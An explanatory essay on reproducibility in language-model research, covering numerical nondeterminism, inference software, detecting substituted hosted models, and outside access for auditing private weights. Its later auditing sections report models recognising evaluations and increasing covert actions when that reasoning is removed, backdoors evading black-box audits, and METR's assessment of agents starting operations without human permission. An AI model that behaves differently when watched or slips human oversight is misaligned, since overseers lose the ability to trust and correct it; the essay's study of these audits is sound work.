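Language models usually run in 16-bit formats, which round much more coarsely than 32-bit formats, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In the common BF16 format, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just enough to round the total up to 1.0078. Adding them to 1 one at a time leaves the total at 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, both orders give the same answer.

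A model computes each activation by adding up many products, often thousands. Graphics processors split these sums into pieces, and the split depends on several things unrelated to the prompt, including the batch size, which is the number of requests processed together. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that servers group requests that arrive at about the same time, so the same prompt can end up in batches of different sizes.

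Yuan and colleagues attribute the differences partly to the order in which parallel threads finish. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* disputes this common explanation. The lab repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got exactly the same result each time, down to the last bit. But computing one row alone gave a different result from computing it in a batch of 2,048. On a shared server, a user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are sending requests, even at a temperature of 0.

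Software can prevent this by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, though this usually makes it slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes such a mode for SGLang, a popular program for running models. Results can still differ between graphics processors. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), the standard software libraries use different methods for different chips, and Nvidia's chip generations round sums in different, undocumented ways.

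### How much results vary

These differences are tiny, but a model's next word can depend on them. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one setup. On another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. At a temperature of 0, the program always picks the most likely word, so the two answers diverged from there.

Yuan and colleagues ran four models at a temperature of 0 on twelve setups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the setups, in percentage points, for two of the models. BF16 and FP16 are 16-bit number formats, and FP32 is a 32-bit format.

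| Model | Test | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME 2024 | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH-500 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AIME 2024 | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH-500 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

The DeepSeek model writes out long chains of reasoning, so an early difference can affect more of the text that follows. AIME also has only 30 problems, so one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points. Average scores on the larger test, MATH-500, were fairly stable, but the text of the answers varied. In BF16, the DeepSeek model's answers to more than 90% of the MATH-500 problems differed somewhere among the twelve setups, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

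Running a model in FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of running it in 16 bits. Yuan and colleagues' LayerCast method stores the weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32, which uses 34% less memory than FP32 and keeps the share of diverging answers below 3.4%. Researchers who only need an average can instead sample many answers. In BF16, the standard deviation of the DeepSeek model's average AIME score across six setups was 1.7 points with 16 runs per problem and 0.4 points with 64.

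The choice of software can matter more than rounding. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) tested five open-weight models with six programs for running them. They kept the weights, prompts and type of graphics processor the same across programs, and used a batch size of one and a temperature of 0.

| Model | Test | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | GSM8K | 61.9% | 78.5% |
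| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 74.3% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3 30B | GSM8K | 91.7% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | GPQA Diamond | 40.2% | 45.5% |

A program called Ollama produced the lowest scores in the first two rows, mostly because its default settings added an extra start-of-text marker to the prompt and penalized the model for repeating words. Removing the marker raised the DeepSeek model's score by 7.4 points, and turning off the repetition penalty raised it by 11.7. Researchers can correct such settings once they know about them.

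Smaller differences remained after these corrections. For example, many programs save time by reusing calculations for text they have already processed. Turning this off in Ollama changed the DeepSeek model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, by 3.5 points, or seven questions. No single optimization consistently raised or lowered scores. To claim that one model beats another by a point on a test of this size, researchers therefore need to run both models on the same software, preferably more than once.

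Small numerical errors matter less in interpretability experiments that read probabilities directly than in those that generate text, where an error in one probability can change the words that follow. Pape and colleagues usually found errors of less than 0.01 in the log-probability of the top word before two programs' answers diverged. By comparison, "leaves" led "water" by 3 in the toy version of the pillow test. Tests that require an exact match are more fragile, as Eichin and colleagues found with Pythia's memorized passages.

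A fixed copy of a small model is also easier to store and run. In FP32, the weights of Pythia's largest model take up about 48 gigabytes, which fits on one large graphics processor. The weights of a model with 1.1 trillion parameters, like Amazon's Ergo, would take up about 4.4 terabytes.

### When someone else runs the open weights

Few universities can run the largest open-weight models, so many researchers pay a company to host them. This brings back some of the problems of closed models. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists models a host could substitute to save money, such as a smaller model, a quantized copy or a model from another family. The host could make the substitution for only some requests, or give the genuine model to anyone who seems to be running a benchmark.

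Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored differently on the same mathematics exam depending on which company hosted it. Each score was an average of 32 runs, so chance is unlikely to explain large gaps, but different software and settings could explain them without any host being dishonest.

A routing service adds another uncertainty because it sends requests for one model to several hosts. In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie used the routing service OpenRouter to classify sentences from British party manifestos. They conclude that using open weights at a temperature of 0, the usual advice to social scientists, does not make such work reproducible.

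Asking a model for its name does not reliably identify it. Cai and colleagues could often make other models claim to be Llama by adding one sentence to the system prompt. They also trained classifiers to distinguish a model's text from that of its quantized copies, but none exceeded 52% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Token probabilities provide a stronger check, but not every host returns them.

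### How a test can detect a substitute

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, developed a test that needs only the host's replies and a trusted copy of the weights. The auditor sends ordinary prompts and then uses the local copy to calculate how surprising each reply is:

z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σv)

Here s is a token's surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the local model assigns to it. H and v are the mean and variance of the surprisal under the model's predicted distribution at that position, and the sums run over all the tokens in the reply. If a reply has a total surprisal of 52, the expected total is 40, and the variances add up to 9, then z is (52 − 40)/√9, or 4. Replies that came from the model should mostly have z values near zero.

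Honest hosts may use different temperatures and other settings, which make all their replies somewhat more or less surprising. The test therefore finds the temperature that brings the batch's total z closest to zero, then counts the replies that still score above 3. A substitute model that answers only a tenth of the requests will still produce some replies above 3 after this adjustment.

To decide what count was too high, Mei and colleagues generated replies from the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For each configuration, they found the count that 95% of simulated honest audits did not exceed, and they used the highest of these counts as the threshold. With 200 replies, the threshold was between 5 and 8, depending on the model and the length of the replies.

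They then tried the test on 26 ordinary hosts of Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B. No host had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. To measure detection, they mixed real replies from other models into replies from the genuine model. The table shows how often the test detected a substitute that answered 10% of 200 requests.

| Advertised model | Substitute | Short replies | Long replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
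| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from another company's servers | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's servers | 42% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 26B, a cheaper relative | 89% | 100% |

The test works well for models that are clearly different, and an audit costs less than 16 cents in API charges. It is much weaker at detecting the previous release of the same model. On long replies from the developer's own servers, the test caught that release at most 7% of the time, even when the older release answered a quarter of the requests. This is a serious gap for researchers, because an old version under a new name would mislead a study of how a model had changed.

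Quantized copies can pass too. The test flagged the eight hosts serving four-bit versions in at most 1.3% of audits with short replies. Mei and colleagues had counted some quantized versions as legitimate, which is reasonable for a customer checking whether a company is cheating, but a researcher who requires the published weights at full precision needs a stricter test. The test also flagged one Qwen host in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones, although that host openly states that it adds its own system prompt. After a positive result, the auditor therefore still has to find out what is unusual about the host.

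Outsiders can't use this test on GPT or Claude because it requires the weights of the advertised model. Researchers who use hosted open weights can run it before and after a study, but they can be much surer which model they are using if they run the published file themselves.

### Lost files and the withdrawal of the Pile

Michaelov and colleagues warn that developers may update open weights or take them down, and advise researchers to keep a copy that they can share if the licence allows it. If it does, one surviving copy is enough for other researchers to repeat the work. Otherwise, the original team can rerun its own experiment but can't supply the model to anyone else.

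Code disappears as well. Pape and colleagues examined 9,018 machine learning papers from 2023 to 2025 whose authors had run open-weight models themselves. Of these papers, 6,098 linked directly to a code repository on GitHub, but in 460 cases the repository had been deleted, was empty or contained only documentation. Only 3,860 of the repositories listed the software needed to run the code.

Training data is the hardest part of a model version to keep available, because sharing it can mean sharing other people's work. According to *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025), EleutherAI openly said the Pile contained unlicensed data already in wide use. One part, Books3, consisted largely of copyrighted books, and its host removed it in 2023. The Pile's original host has also taken down the full collection.

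The withdrawal does not affect Pythia's weights or checkpoints, so researchers can still run most published experiments on its activations and circuits. Retraining the models or tracing a memorized passage to its training step requires the original text, though anyone with a copy of the tokenized text that EleutherAI published for Pythia can rebuild the batches. But tokens are easy to convert back into words, so the tokenized version may face the same legal objections.

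Even with every training token, retraining on different hardware would probably not produce identical weights, because rounding differences affect training as well as running the model, and each training step builds on the last. A researcher could reasonably hope, at most, for a model with similar scores and mechanisms, as in the PolyPythias runs.

Newer collections avoid the legal problem by leaving out the disputed material. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text, including more than 130,000 English-language books from the Library of Congress. In the United States, books published before 1929 were in the public domain by 2024, so the collection's books are much older on average than those in an ordinary library. The collection also has a larger share of code than the Pile. Developers could train a new suite on the collection to test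 whether findings from Pythia replicate, but they couldn't use it to find where Pythia learned a particular sentence.

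## Whether outsiders can study private weights

Researchers can read a model's activations without having a copy of its weights. They could send code to the computers that run the model, or work at the company. A company could therefore allow white-box research on a model without publishing it. How useful this is depends on what auditors miss without such access and on whether anyone else can check their findings.

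### What an audit can show from outputs alone

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors who can only send prompts and read replies can show that a model has a fault but not that it lacks one. They can't try every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter and may easily miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular phrase. They also can't test the model separately from its filters, and a developer who knows the test can train the model to pass it without fixing the fault.

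Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one in 10,000 prompts of some kind. The chance that n random prompts of that kind reveal nothing is:

(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

If a backdoor is triggered by one in 10,000 prompts of the kind an auditor samples, the auditor has a 37% chance of missing it after 10,000 prompts and a 5% chance after about 30,000. Running 30,000 prompts through an API is easy. But the result applies only to the kind of prompt sampled, and if that kind never includes the backdoor's phrase, running more prompts won't reveal it.

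With the weights, auditors can use gradients to search for inputs that make the model misbehave, or alter its activations directly. They can also fine-tune it to see whether a dangerous ability has survived safety training. Casper and colleagues also suggest a test for sycophancy. If no classifier could identify a user as liberal or conservative from the model's activations, the model would be unlikely to tailor its answers to the user's politics. This is reasonable, but the test would rarely establish whether a model is sycophantic. A capable model given the statement "I'm a conservative" will almost certainly represent that fact somewhere, and finding it would not show that the model tailors its answers to it.

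Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to training data, code, documentation and internal test results. Anthropic's later auditing game supports this request better than the request for weights, because the successful teams benefited most clearly from the training data.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) concludes that in every audit, auditors must at least be able to query the finished model. Developers can get very different models from the same training data, recipe or architecture, so auditors can't work out from any of these how the finished model behaves. Queries reveal little about trade secrets, and auditors can use them to try situations that haven't come up yet. Auditors can also run the same test on any model, whereas they would have to train a sparse autoencoder for each one. This matters for laws such as New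 York City's Local Law 144, which requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools from many different makers.

They treat an audit as a statistical test in which the starting hypothesis resembles a legal presumption. In the example above, the auditor would have to find a dangerous answer if the law presumed the model was safe, while the company would have to produce the 30,000 harmless answers if the law presumed it was unsafe.

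The two papers are compatible on many points. Cen and Alur accept that black-box audits miss some things, such as the developers' intentions, and that auditors often need more access, such as to token probabilities. But they say that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system behaves in practice. They reason that a program, unlike a hiring manager, can't behave differently to impress an auditor.

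That guarantee no longer holds for models that can recognize a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment that Apollo, which tests models for deception, ran with OpenAI on its o3 model. Removing passages in which o3 reasoned that it was being evaluated raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a second comparison, inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Ordinary API customers could not have run this experiment, because they can't edit the model's reasoning. It did not require the weights either, so it supports grey-box access more directly than white-box access.

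### Between an API and a download

Companies have several ways to give outsiders more access than an ordinary API provides without publishing the weights. These differ in who could repeat an experiment.

| Arrangement | What a researcher can do | Who can repeat the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API | Send prompts and read replies | Any customer, until the provider changes or retires the model |
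| Grey-box interface | See probabilities, edit reasoning or fine-tune the model | Anyone to whom the company gives the same interface |
| Research API | Run code on the model's internals without copying the weights | Anyone the company admits, while it keeps that version |
| Secure site at the company | Examine the model with few technical limits | The company's staff and any later visitors |
| Remote service for open weights | Run code on a model too large for the researcher's own computers | Anyone who can run the published file |
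| Public download | Anything the weights allow | Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware |

A research API has to return useful numbers without revealing the model's weights. This is difficult because much of a model's computation consists of multiplying a vector x by a weight matrix W. An auditor who saw x and Wx for enough inputs could work out W. If x has two entries, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) are enough, because they give the first and second columns of W. Casper and colleagues therefore say that a ban on sharing weights is neither necessary nor sufficient for security. Sharing a small subset of the weights may be harmless, while some combinations of weights and activations may let an auditor reconstruct the rest.

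*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* warns that evaluators could use even a model's output probabilities to infer the length of its vectors. Pythia 12B, for example, computes about 50,000 scores for each prompt from one vector of 5,120 numbers. A researcher with complete lists of scores for enough prompts could detect that the scores vary in only about 5,120 independent ways.

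A company can limit leaks by giving auditors mock versions of the model and data. The auditors write and debug their tests on these, and the company then runs the finished tests on the real model. If the auditors published their code, any other group could inspect it and try it on an open model, but only the company could repeat the original run.

Auditors who need more freedom could work at the company. Casper and colleagues compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. They also propose preventing leaks with non-disclosure agreements like those financial auditors sign, but such agreements may also keep auditors from publishing details that other researchers need. *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), by the British security think tank RUSI, matches types of access with their risks and suggests ways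 to reduce those risks.

Auditors can at least record which private model they examined. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, recommend that investigators who have the weights save a hash of them, a short code calculated from the file that changes if any part of it does. If two teams visited a company a year apart, matching hashes would show that both had examined the same weights. Investigators with only an API can save the replies, the times and the stated version, but they can't rule out an unannounced update to the model.

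The National Deep Inference Fabric lets researchers study open-weight models using NNsight, a Python library for writing programs that read or change chosen activations. The service runs these programs on its own copy of the model and returns the results. Other researchers can check the results on their own computers because the weights are public. A company could offer similar access to a closed model, but it would have to restrict what the programs could return.

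Companies may want this kind of software for their own staff. Tinker is a service for fine-tuning and running open-weight models. Redwood Research, which had early access, points out in *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* that researchers can do much of their work through such an interface without direct access to the weights. AI companies could therefore let fewer of their own researchers, human or AI, reach sensitive weights, which would make theft less likely. A company that built such a system for its employees would have less to build for outsiders.

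### What evaluators have been given

Companies have mostly given outside evaluators better black-box access. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that the deepest access any listed evaluator had to GPT-5 was an API with the safety filters off and a version of the model that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. The longest continuous access lasted between two and three weeks.

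Some evaluators had less time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects dates showing that the biosecurity group SecureBio tested early versions of GPT-5.5 for eight days. The UK's AI Security Institute received Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before its launch. Under the European Union's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. As of January 2026, *Expanding External Access* reported that no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model.

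The same month, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. The best existing practice reached only the first. At the second, auditors would see more non-public information and rely less on the company's word. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels are not yet feasible. They want auditors to have access to model internals, training processes, records and staff, depending on the purpose of the audit, and they want findings to lapse when the system changes enough to undermine them.

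Soon afterwards, a pilot by METR, a non-profit evaluator, went further than earlier evaluations. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, those models' unedited reasoning, and private information about how it used and monitored them. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small operations of this kind but could not make them very hard to stop.

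Readers can't repeat METR's tests on the internal models, so they have to rely on METR's independence. The companies had no right to approve the final report, but any of them could withdraw silently before approving the release of its information. They could also redact private details, and METR mentioned redactions only if it thought they mattered greatly to its conclusions. METR also says that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. These disclosures make the report easier to assess, but they also show how much an evaluator depends on good relations with the companies it evaluates.

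Companies also still decide who gets access. Claude Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September 2026, and ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says that Anthropic did not let the UK institute test it beforehand, although similar American organizations could. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing.

Later that month, AI companies promised outside evaluators access like an employee's, as Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recounts. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive such access and would publish its risk assessments. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* pilots with METR, Apollo, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire, with rules for a secure on-site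 environment, disputes and publication.

OpenAI's pilots are limited in time and scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine attempts to align or control them. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the programme appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but welcomes the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily.

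Employee-level access might not include the weights, since a company that followed Redwood's suggestion wouldn't give them to most of its own researchers. But such access could let evaluators see models at earlier stages of training, which is valuable for much the same reason as Pythia's checkpoints. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught some recent incidents, because the problems arose much earlier in development.

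### What Anthropic found in its own model

Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview shows what a company can learn from internal access that outsiders lack. In 0.8% of cases, the model wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Using probes and a tool that turns activations into text, Anthropic found signs of the same suspicion, left unstated, in 6.5% of cases. Apollo Research cites these figures as a reason to give evaluators access to activations.

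Evaluators who can read the model's full reasoning could check the first figure, but checking the second requires access to the model's activations. Outsiders can build similar probes for open models, as Nguyen and colleagues did for Llama, but that would test the method, not the figure for Mythos.

The missing check matters because a probe meant to detect test awareness can detect formatting instead, as Devbunova's first probe did. Anthropic's tools are different and may be much better. But the gap between Anthropic's two figures is only 5.7 percentage points, so a false-positive rate of about 6% could account for nearly all of it.

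Anthropic also suppressed internal representations related to test awareness in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, and some kinds of misbehaviour increased. This is better evidence that the representations affect behaviour, though steering can have unrelated effects, as Nguyen and colleagues found with their emoticon feature. An outside team with access to Mythos's activations could check Anthropic's results by trying reformatted prompts and irrelevant features.

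Apollo proposes that when a company uses activations or steering in its own safety tests, outside evaluators should get equivalent access unless the company can show they don't need it. Apollo would benefit from this rule, since it evaluates models for these companies. The rule is still fairly modest, because it would require companies to share only methods they already use.

### Whether to publish the weights

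Controlled access lets a company choose who examines its model, while public weights are open to any critic. Devbunova showed that a probe on Llama had learned formatting, and von Klinski and colleagues showed that several lie detectors failed on new tests. Neither needed Meta's permission. Both results counted against the methods involved, and a company selecting a few auditors might not have chosen anyone who would run those tests.

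Publishing weights also gives them to people who want to misuse them. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) uses the example of Mythos Preview, which discovered thousands of new security flaws in all the major operating systems and browsers, and wrote programs to exploit them without human help. A model like this could help defenders repair software, but also help attackers exploit systems that nobody has repaired yet. A company can suspend an API customer or add a filter, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. Casper and colleagues point out that users can also undo much of a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on a few harmful examples.

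Thinking Machines, which publishes open-weight models, favours releasing powerful ones in stages. A developer might begin with a monitored API, then offer fine-tuning on its own servers or give the model to vetted defenders, and publish the weights only when the evidence supports it. The company argues that open weights let people inspect and revise a model's assumptions, and keep expertise from concentrating in a few laboratories. It also sells Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in good open models.

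Inkling's developer applied part of this approach to the model. It tested the model internally, gave four outside organizations early access, and fine-tuned it to see how dangerous someone else could make it. It then published the weights because they were unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. Comparing a model with existing ones is a sensible test for a single release but weaker as a general rule. If every developer compares its model with the most capable one already available, one company's careless release makes it easier for the others to justify theirs.

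Redwood and Anthropic would restrict access more. Redwood's proposal would let fewer people reach sensitive weights, even inside a company. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Instead, it gives selected evaluators deep access and has them share their evidence and conclusions. This arrangement is a reasonable way to assess a dangerous new model, but other researchers can't repeat the work.

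The argument about misuse is much weaker for old models. Thinking Machines notes that a model a company withholds today may become safe enough to publish later. Small open-weight models now match GPT-5 on Artificial Analysis' main index, so publishing the March 2023 version of GPT-4 would probably give attackers little that they can't already download. OpenAI might still want to protect details of the model's design, but publishing it would let researchers rerun the prime-number test, try new prompts and look inside the model for the cause of its answers.
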